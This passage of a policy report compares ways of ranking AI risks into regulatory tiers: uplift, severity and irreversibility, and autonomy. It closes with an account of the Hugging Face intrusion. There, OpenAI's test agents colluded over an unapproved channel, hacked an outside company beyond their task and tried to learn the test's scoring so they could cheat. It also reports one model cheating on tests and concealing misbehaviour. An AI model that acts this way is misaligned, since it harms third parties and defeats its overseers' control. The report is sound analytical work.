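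For each scenario they first estimated yearly losses in dollars without useful help from AI, based on past attacks and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change for attackers with AI. They divide the resulting uplift into three kinds:

- efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it;
- volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, where the number of attacks is attackers × attempts per attacker;
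- target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, for which they have no simple formula.

Small changes can have a large combined effect because the factors multiply. In an invented example, 100 attackers make 20 attempts each, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success, for a total loss of $2 million. With AI, 120 attackers make 25 attempts each, succeed 3 per cent of the time and cause $60,000 of damage per success. Efficacy uplift and volume uplift are both 1.5, and damage per success rises by a factor of 1.2. The total loss becomes $5.4 million, or 2.7 times as much.

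The researchers used two sets of security tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to connect AI's abilities to these factors. They asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step using a model that can solve a given task. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible losses.

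In the simulation, the AI of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in amateur email fraud, where AI can write personalised messages and gather information about victims. No single factor caused most of the increase across the scenarios. Losses rose much further in a second simulation, which assumed a model that could reliably solve every task in both sets of tests.

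The evidence for target uplift was mixed. For ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, AI brought more attackers to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster at large sites than at small ones, but their successes against large sites grew less.

### How far to trust the estimates

These results depend heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The same model's test scores had helped to define what "current" AI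 could do.

The researchers could compare the two methods on the one scenario that both covered. Claude's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, the model understates the risk in most of its scenarios.

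The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

AI seemed to reduce losses in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's reasoning was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which excluded some of the rare but very costly outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the method of estimation.

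Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and a government should not use a 2.7 or a 1.4 produced this way to assign a tier. The method is more useful for locating the source of a disagreement. Two officials who rank a model differently could find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage, and then look for evidence on that factor.

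### Novices, experts and defenders

A single uplift number also doesn't show who receives the help. In a hypothetical example, AI helps both novices and experts carry out attacks. A novice's successful attack kills 10 people, and an expert's kills 1,000.

| Attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference | Attempts | Added successes | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
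| Novices | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 10 | 2 | 2,000 |

A government would rank help to novices higher if it measured the ratio or the number of added successes, but help to experts higher if it measured the difference or the number of added deaths.

The available evidence doesn't show which group gains more. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can get more from AI because they can spot mistakes and ask precise questions. In the cyber model, uplift did not rise or fall consistently with the attacker's skill. The baseline also differs by group. Raman and colleagues think a web search is a fair comparison for people with little training, but technical books and documents may be a better one for skilled attackers. A tier based on uplift would therefore have to state whose uplift it measures, or use the highest figure for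 any group.

AI's help to experts is harder to measure than its help to novices, because fewer experts are available for a trial. Researchers also can't realistically test how much AI helps a state agency steal another state's secrets. A ranking based only on trials would therefore mostly reflect how much AI helps novices.

The formulas also leave out defenders, who can use the same models. If AI raises attackers' success rate from 2 to 3 per cent but lets defenders stop a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the rate returns to 2 per cent. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' use of AI because they thought attackers were likely to adopt it faster. Their figures therefore cover only attackers' gains, and the net effect could be smaller.

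How much defenders can recover depends on the field. A software company can send customers a fix over the internet, whereas new physical defences against biological or chemical weapons are often slower and more expensive. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest that it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for those weapons than for cyberattacks. Subtracting defenders' gains in cybersecurity would bring legitimate use back into the ranking, because defence is a legitimate use.

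## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and US state laws: ranking by severity and irreversibility

Uplift is how much a model improves an attacker's chances. But a small improvement matters far more for an attack that could start a pandemic than for one that could deface a website. Governments could instead rank capabilities by how bad the worst plausible outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it.

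To rank this way, an official lists the harms a capability could lead to, discards those with no believable chain of events behind them, and ranks the capability by the worst one left. Once a harm passes that check, the rank doesn't depend on how likely it is or how many people use the capability for ordinary work.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

The best-known company version is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April of that year. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

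- plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe: a believable scenario ends in severe harm;
- net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with so few resources, using tools from about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

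OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a risk must meet all five criteria to qualify, whereas members of the chemical treaty only take their factors into account. None of the five criteria concerns commercial use. The "net new" criterion is a form of marginal uplift test with a fixed baseline. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research).

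OpenAI does not rank risks by severity alone. Few harms are worse or more permanent than a nuclear explosion, yet OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risks in Research Categories, a secondary group that it studies but does not fully track. It says that capabilities in this group either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or pose no direct risk themselves. Difficulty of measurement is the more likely reason for the nuclear entry, since OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

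Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the second version also no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Such harm would not easily meet the fifth criterion, because public trust tends to decline slowly and it is hard to show that the damage is irreversible.

The fifth criterion is looser than it looks because the word "or" lets a harm qualify by meeting either condition. If attackers stopped every card payment in a country, people would notice within minutes, so the harm would qualify even if engineers restored the system within a week. Irreversibility can help a capability get onto OpenAI's list, but it does not determine its rank there.

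### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines two capability levels for each area it tracks. At the High level, a model significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. At the Critical level, it creates a new way of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
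| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Exploits zero-days in many hardened systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

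A High model needs protection against theft during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

OpenAI uses severity to choose the areas, then sets the levels by what a model can do and how new the danger is. No entry in the table includes a number of deaths. Novelty is only loosely linked to severity. A new kind of attack may well be worse than a familiar one, and OpenAI says a new biological threat could kill millions, but thousands of copies of an old attack could do more damage than one new attack.

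### Which version is in force

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for tightening its safeguards.

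The second version of the framework, published in April 2025, seems to remain in force alongside newer safety practices. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it, and linked to it on 1 September when announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described rules still in development for the written safety evidence the company wants before a training run continues. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety reviews at each stage from research to public release, as *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes.

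### The figures in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with the act, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

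The statute counts serious injuries together with deaths. It also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different term, "critical harm", and a threshold of 100 people. Later amendments rewrote the act to follow California's law, and the two states now appear to use the same figures.

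| Definition | People | Money | Single incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second version | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not required |
| California, and apparently New York as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to property, or loss of it | Required |
| New York as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not required |

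An AI-assisted poisoning that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. California's threshold also applies only to harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model for a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion in total, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

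These state figures set a single threshold, and a developer has to manage the risks above it. OpenAI added three tiers of its own for each of several risks. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, it describes the upper two tiers in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. The framework's severe-harm figure is at least 40 times California's for people and at least 200 times for money, yet a model would land in the same tier under either document. The size of the harm seems to have had very little influence on where OpenAI drew the lines between tiers.

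The legal requirements widened the range of risks that OpenAI covers. Its governance framework includes harmful manipulation, but the company has not yet set tiers for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better against this risk than testing it beforehand.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

People who call an AI risk irreversible may be talking about the harm, the release of a model, or the loss of control over it.

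Death is the clearest irreversible harm, but reversibility doesn't cleanly separate biological harm from cyber harm. A company that loses its files to an attacker can often restore them from backups, and a bank can repay stolen money. But nobody can make stolen medical records private again, and patients may die if an attack shuts down a hospital. Under the EU AI Act, regulators also consider reversibility when they decide which uses of AI to list as high-risk.

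Publishing a model's weights is irreversible even if no harm follows, because the developer can't recall the copies. This matters more if the model becomes more capable later. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that new tools, or new ways of using more computing power when a model answers, could make an older model dangerous. A developer can move a hosted model into a higher tier and add safeguards, but moving a published model up a tier doesn't change the copies people already have.

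Losing control means people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a system. It can last for minutes or for good. In the highest of OpenAI's tiers for this risk, a model could acquire resources and expand while people were trying to stop it. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion, showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has yet to test that claim, but since he counts 80 incidents, he seems to be using the phrase for lapses the company recovered from as well as for anything permanent.

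A model can be irreversible in one of these ways and not in the others, as three invented cases show:

| Case | Harm | Release | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model helps someone make a poison that kills 60 people | Permanent | The developer can withdraw the model | Never lost |
| Criminals use a published model to lock a company's files, and the company restores them | Mostly repaired | Permanent | Never lost |
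| An agent copies itself to unknown computers but does no damage | None so far | The developer never released it | Lost until someone finds every copy |

Each kind calls for a different precaution. The risk of permanent harm is a reason to prevent attacks rather than rely on cleaning up after them. Because a release is permanent, developers have to test a model before publishing it. The third case calls for containment while the developer is still training and testing the model, when nobody outside the company has access.

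### When only one harm can be repaired

Suppose a government is ranking two AI capabilities. One could help attackers shut down a country's payment systems, and the other could help them release a pathogen. The figures below are invented. The pathogen's $200 billion represents 20,000 deaths valued at $10 million each.

| | Payment systems | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 10% | 1% |
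| Loss if it happens | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Share of the loss later recovered | 80% | None |
| Expected lasting loss | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |

The two capabilities have the same expected loss, but the pathogen's lasting loss is five times as large. If the top tier started at $1 billion, ranking by expected loss would put both in it, while ranking by lasting loss would include only the pathogen.

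If the government's analysts had already subtracted recovered losses when they estimated the $20 billion, they should not subtract them again, and the tie would stand. One could still argue for ranking the pathogen higher because governments learn from mistakes they survive. After one attack on the payment system, officials could strengthen it and correct their estimates. They could also learn from a pandemic, but only after 20,000 people had died.

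The new order also depends on the smallest number in the table, the 1 per cent chance of a pathogen attack. Few analysts could confidently distinguish that from a 0.1 per cent chance, but at 0.1 per cent the expected lasting loss falls to $0.2 billion and the payment systems move ahead.

### The Oxford proposal for risk tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work out what risk tiers for advanced AI should look like. Caputo and colleagues, who wrote up the discussion in June 2025, define the tiers by expected harm. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", and the writers want developers to commit in advance to the measures each tier requires.

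They would place a system on a grid by the likelihood and severity of a harm. In their illustration, an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one are both acceptable. A 95 per cent chance of the first and a 5 per cent chance of the second are both unacceptable.

If the insignificant harm counts as 1 unit and the serious harm as S units, and a single limit on expected harm separates acceptable from unacceptable, these numbers imply a limit between 0.85 and 0.95 and a value of S between about 17 and 95. But a pandemic is far more than 95 times as bad as an insignificant harm. For a harm 10,000 times as bad, the same limit would allow a chance of less than 0.01 per cent. The example was only meant to show the idea, but tiers built on expected harm would require officials to estimate very small probabilities for the harms that worry them most.

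Caputo and colleagues think this approach suits cybersecurity best because the field has long experience and existing systems for reporting attacks. AI will also probably cause minor cyber harms before major ones, which gives analysts incidents to count.

Numerical estimates don't work for other risks. The outcomes of losing control vary so much that any estimate of severity has very wide margins of error, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. For these risks, officials would write out a core set of scenarios. A system would go in the top tier if a harmful scenario could come about in full, and in a lower tier if it could come about only in part. Where even scenarios are impossible, officials would rank systems by capability. Borderline systems would go in the higher tier, with a safety buffer that grows with the uncertainty of the measurements and is larger for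 higher tiers.

Developers would classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release. A developer could lower a system's tier by choosing its own safeguards, as long as they reduced the risk enough, or by applying a set fixed by the regulator. Letting developers choose is more flexible, but a fixed set may be safer while nobody is sure how well safeguards work or whether to trust companies' judgement of them.

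The proposal considers legitimate use, but at a later stage than the chemical treaty does. Officials would first set a system's tier by its possible harms, and only then ask whether its benefits justify releasing it or relaxing its safeguards. A widely used model in a high tier would stay there even if officials approved its release. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet weigh benefits against harms well, because a model's contribution to curing cancer is hard to predict and even harder to compare with deaths from a terrorist attack. Until measurement improves, they would base the tiers on harm alone.

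### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to collect severity judgements. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

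Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and then assuming that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

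These were the five most severe risks if nothing changed:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
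| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages are too close together to support a ranking. First and fifth place are 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but even the highest and lowest of them have overlapping intervals. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even with precautions, they gave no risk a chance below 5 per cent.

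Precautions also changed the order of the risks. The chance of catastrophe from competition dropped to 7 per cent. Environmental harm, which is not among the five most severe risks, stayed at 12 per cent, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. A government would therefore have to say whether it was ranking risks before or after precautions.

The Delphi severity scale starts its "catastrophic" level at either $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, which equates one death with $100,000. California's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties equate one casualty with $20 million. Neither group was trying to put a price on life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. But this could greatly affect a ranking, because on the Delphi scale a cyberattack can become catastrophic through financial losses much more easily than a pathogen can through deaths.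 OpenAI's definition of severe harm falls in two levels of the scale, because thousands of deaths are "severe" while hundreds of billions of dollars in losses are "catastrophic".

The percentages are the respondents' estimates, not measured frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Several of the 24 risks, such as competition, are not capabilities, and "weapons and cyberattacks" combines two areas that OpenAI ranks separately. The study is better evidence that experts take a wide range of risks seriously, and weaker evidence about which risks should rank highest.

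### Whether every capable model ends up in the top tier

A general-purpose model has many abilities, and a ranking by worst case uses only the most dangerous one. The broader the model, the more likely it is to have at least one ability that could cause severe harm. Suppose each ability independently has a 5 per cent chance of providing a plausible path to such harm. A model with 20 abilities would then have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one such path, and a model with 100 would have a 99.4 per cent chance. If almost every capable model has a catastrophic worst case, a ranking by severity can't distinguish between them.

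Sensible caution makes ranking harder. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Caputo and colleagues warn that as long as attackers can remove or get around safeguards, extremely capable systems may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever their developers do. A model in the top tier can still be a mass-market product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra, its first model at the Critical level, as the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

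The objection is strong against ranking by worst case alone, but weaker against OpenAI's levels. Rather than whether a model could conceivably contribute to disaster, OpenAI assesses whether it can do specific things, such as break into many hardened systems without help. No model before Astra met that description. Defined scenarios therefore distinguish between models, at least until several companies' models can complete them. OpenAI would then need further thresholds above Critical.

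OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would separate more capable models from less capable ones, but it doesn't measure which harm a model could cause or whether anyone could repair it.

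The other way to separate models with the same worst case is to add probability. Suppose three models could each contribute to an attack that kills a million people. If the yearly chances of that happening are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths are 1,000, 10 and 0.1 a year, so the models belong in very different tiers despite their equal severity.

### Estimating events that have never happened

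Those probabilities are hard to estimate. Three years without an attack is weak evidence that the yearly chance is low. If that chance were constant at 63 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent probability of seeing no attack in three years, so a conventional 95 per cent test could not exclude it. Showing by observation alone that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without an attack. Models also change every few months, so even the few years of experience come from different systems.

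Saeri and colleagues found the same difficulty among their experts, who disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Estimates for cybercrime can be based partly on its past record, but no such record exists for misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

Analysts can break a rare event into steps and estimate each one, as Murray and colleagues did in their cyber study. This makes the assumptions visible, but the errors multiply. If an estimate has five factors and each could be too low by a factor of three, the result could be too low by a factor of 243. A safety buffer that covered this error would raise the middle model's 10 expected deaths to 2,430, above the unadjusted figure for the most dangerous of the three. Buffers that wide would put most of the capable models back in the top tier.

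Scenarios avoid the false precision, but they cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Caputo and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to list every harmful scenario for a general-purpose system. The negotiators of the chemical treaty had a much shorter list to consider and still misjudged chlorine. A regulator can add a missing scenario after an attack reveals it and retest the models, but people may already have died by then.

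## The Hugging Face intrusion: ranking by autonomy

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. No person had told them to, and nobody at OpenAI meant to harm the company. A ranking by uplift doesn't cover this incident, because there was no human attacker for the model to help. It might be covered by a ranking based on autonomy, which is how far an AI system acts without a person directing or approving its steps.

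### What happened in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, from 8 July, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July and ended on 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

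Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced the connection the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without losing marks. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because the check they were trying to evade did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

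The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the channel when the attack began soon joined in. OpenAI found that some agents refused. One held back because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

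These findings come from three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the limits of their inquiry and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives, which depends more on the model's summaries.

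### Harm without an attacker

The formula for expected added harm gives zero if nobody attempts an attack, however capable the model is. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

Accidents need a different formula:

- expected accidental harm = number of runs × chance that a run leaves its task and does damage × damage per case

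Capability tests help with the last factor. The middle one depends on a model's tendencies and the conditions in which it runs. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The runs are also not independent. Most of the 700 agents joined an attack that others had started, so testing agents one at a time could have badly underestimated the risk.

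METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol weeks earlier. In its June report, METR (2026) said it had focused on what the model could do because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It also saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour. The intrusion was far from catastrophic, so it does not refute METR's view, but a capability score alone would not have predicted it.

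The incident would not have ranked high by severity either. The agents obtained limited private data and some of the company's credentials, which was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and people regained control within days. OpenAI still called it a "warning shot" because the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

"Autonomy" can refer to ability, meaning what a model can complete alone, or to permission, meaning what its operators let it do without approval. A model that can finish a week's programming by itself may have to ask its user before every change, while a much weaker model may run all night with nobody watching. A government that wants to rank AI by autonomy has to decide which of the two it means.

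### Measuring ability with time horizons

The best-known measure of ability is METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the calculation works:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people need 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as 6 hours.
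2. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly six times, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 per cent.

One formula for such a curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. With an invented horizon of 8 hours and k equal to 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 8-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

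The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Repeating short jobs does not lengthen a model's horizon, because METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The people in the comparison are new to each task, so an 8-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new hire rather than by someone who already knows the project.

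METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need enough tasks that it fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50 per cent point lies beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol had a further problem. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. Here, cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

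| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval equals more than five years of 40-hour weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

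A tier that started at 40 hours would include GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the three methods but exclude it under METR's usual one, which counts cheating as failure. Counting it that way makes sense for an employer, who wants the job done properly, but less sense for a regulator worried about another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. It lowers an agent's rank for getting past a test's rules by finding bugs, the same skill that led to the intrusion.

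### Newer measurements

In November, METR replaced the old task set with one that includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). According to the same report, horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months.

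The models did much worse where success was hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR's tests suggest a horizon of about a week. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring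 training runs to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that METR's chart measures performance on benchmarks and greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He is right that a week-long METR task is not equivalent to a week of ordinary research. But breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks than like research, because the agent can tell at once whether it has got in. The longer horizon may therefore be the better guide for hacking. A regulator who used a single horizon for every kind of work would overrate agents at some jobs and underrate them at others.

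### Permission and the five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats autonomy as something an agent's designers choose, separately from what the agent can do. It defines five levels by the role left to the user. The examples here are from programming.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | A programmer asks for one function and pastes it into a program |
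| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | A programmer and an agent take turns editing the same files |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | An agent plans a payment page and asks which currencies to include |
| 4 | Approver | Accepts or rejects risky steps, and helps if the agent gets stuck | An agent builds the page and asks before putting it online |
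| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent | An agent builds and publishes the page while the programmer reads a log |

The same model can work at any of these levels. This makes permission an attractive basis for regulation, because a government could limit what an agent does unsupervised without restricting who may use the model. A programmer barred from using it at level 5, for example, could still use it at the other four levels.

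### The Bun migration

Legitimate users also want the higher levels of autonomy. In 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The codebase had more than 535,000 lines.

Reading that many lines at one per second would take about 149 hours, or 13 and a half hours a day for 11 days. No engineer could check code carefully at that speed, so most of the work must have been done without anyone approving it line by line. A rule that kept agents at level 3 or below would have ended the project or greatly slowed it, although translating a program is among the most harmless kinds of software work.

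OpenAI's staff also rely heavily on agents. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. Much of an agent's commercial value comes from not having to supervise it, so ranking by autonomy creates the same conflict between hazard and commercial use as ranking by software skill. OpenAI sells these tools and its researchers are unusually keen users, but the conflict would arise even if demand at other companies were much lower.

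### Approval where an action reaches outside

A tier based on permission could still allow projects like Bun if it also depended on what an agent can affect. Agents that rewrite a copy of a program do no damage until somebody puts the new version into use, and the engineer can test the whole result and discard it if it fails. Sending messages, spending money or changing a running system is harder to undo. A rule could therefore let agents work freely inside a closed copy and require a person's approval for any action that affects something outside it.

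This would also keep the number of approvals manageable. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to consider each one. Approving them all would take almost 17 hours, and the person would probably start clicking "yes" without looking. If only 1 per cent of the actions reach outside, approving those would take 10 minutes.

The Hugging Face agents show the limit of such a rule. OpenAI had not allowed them to use the internet or contact one another, so a regulator who ranked them by what they were permitted to affect would have put them in a low tier. That tier would have described what OpenAI intended, but the agents were able to do more.

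Ability therefore has to influence how much supervision the rules require. OpenAI adopted such a rule after the incident and now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

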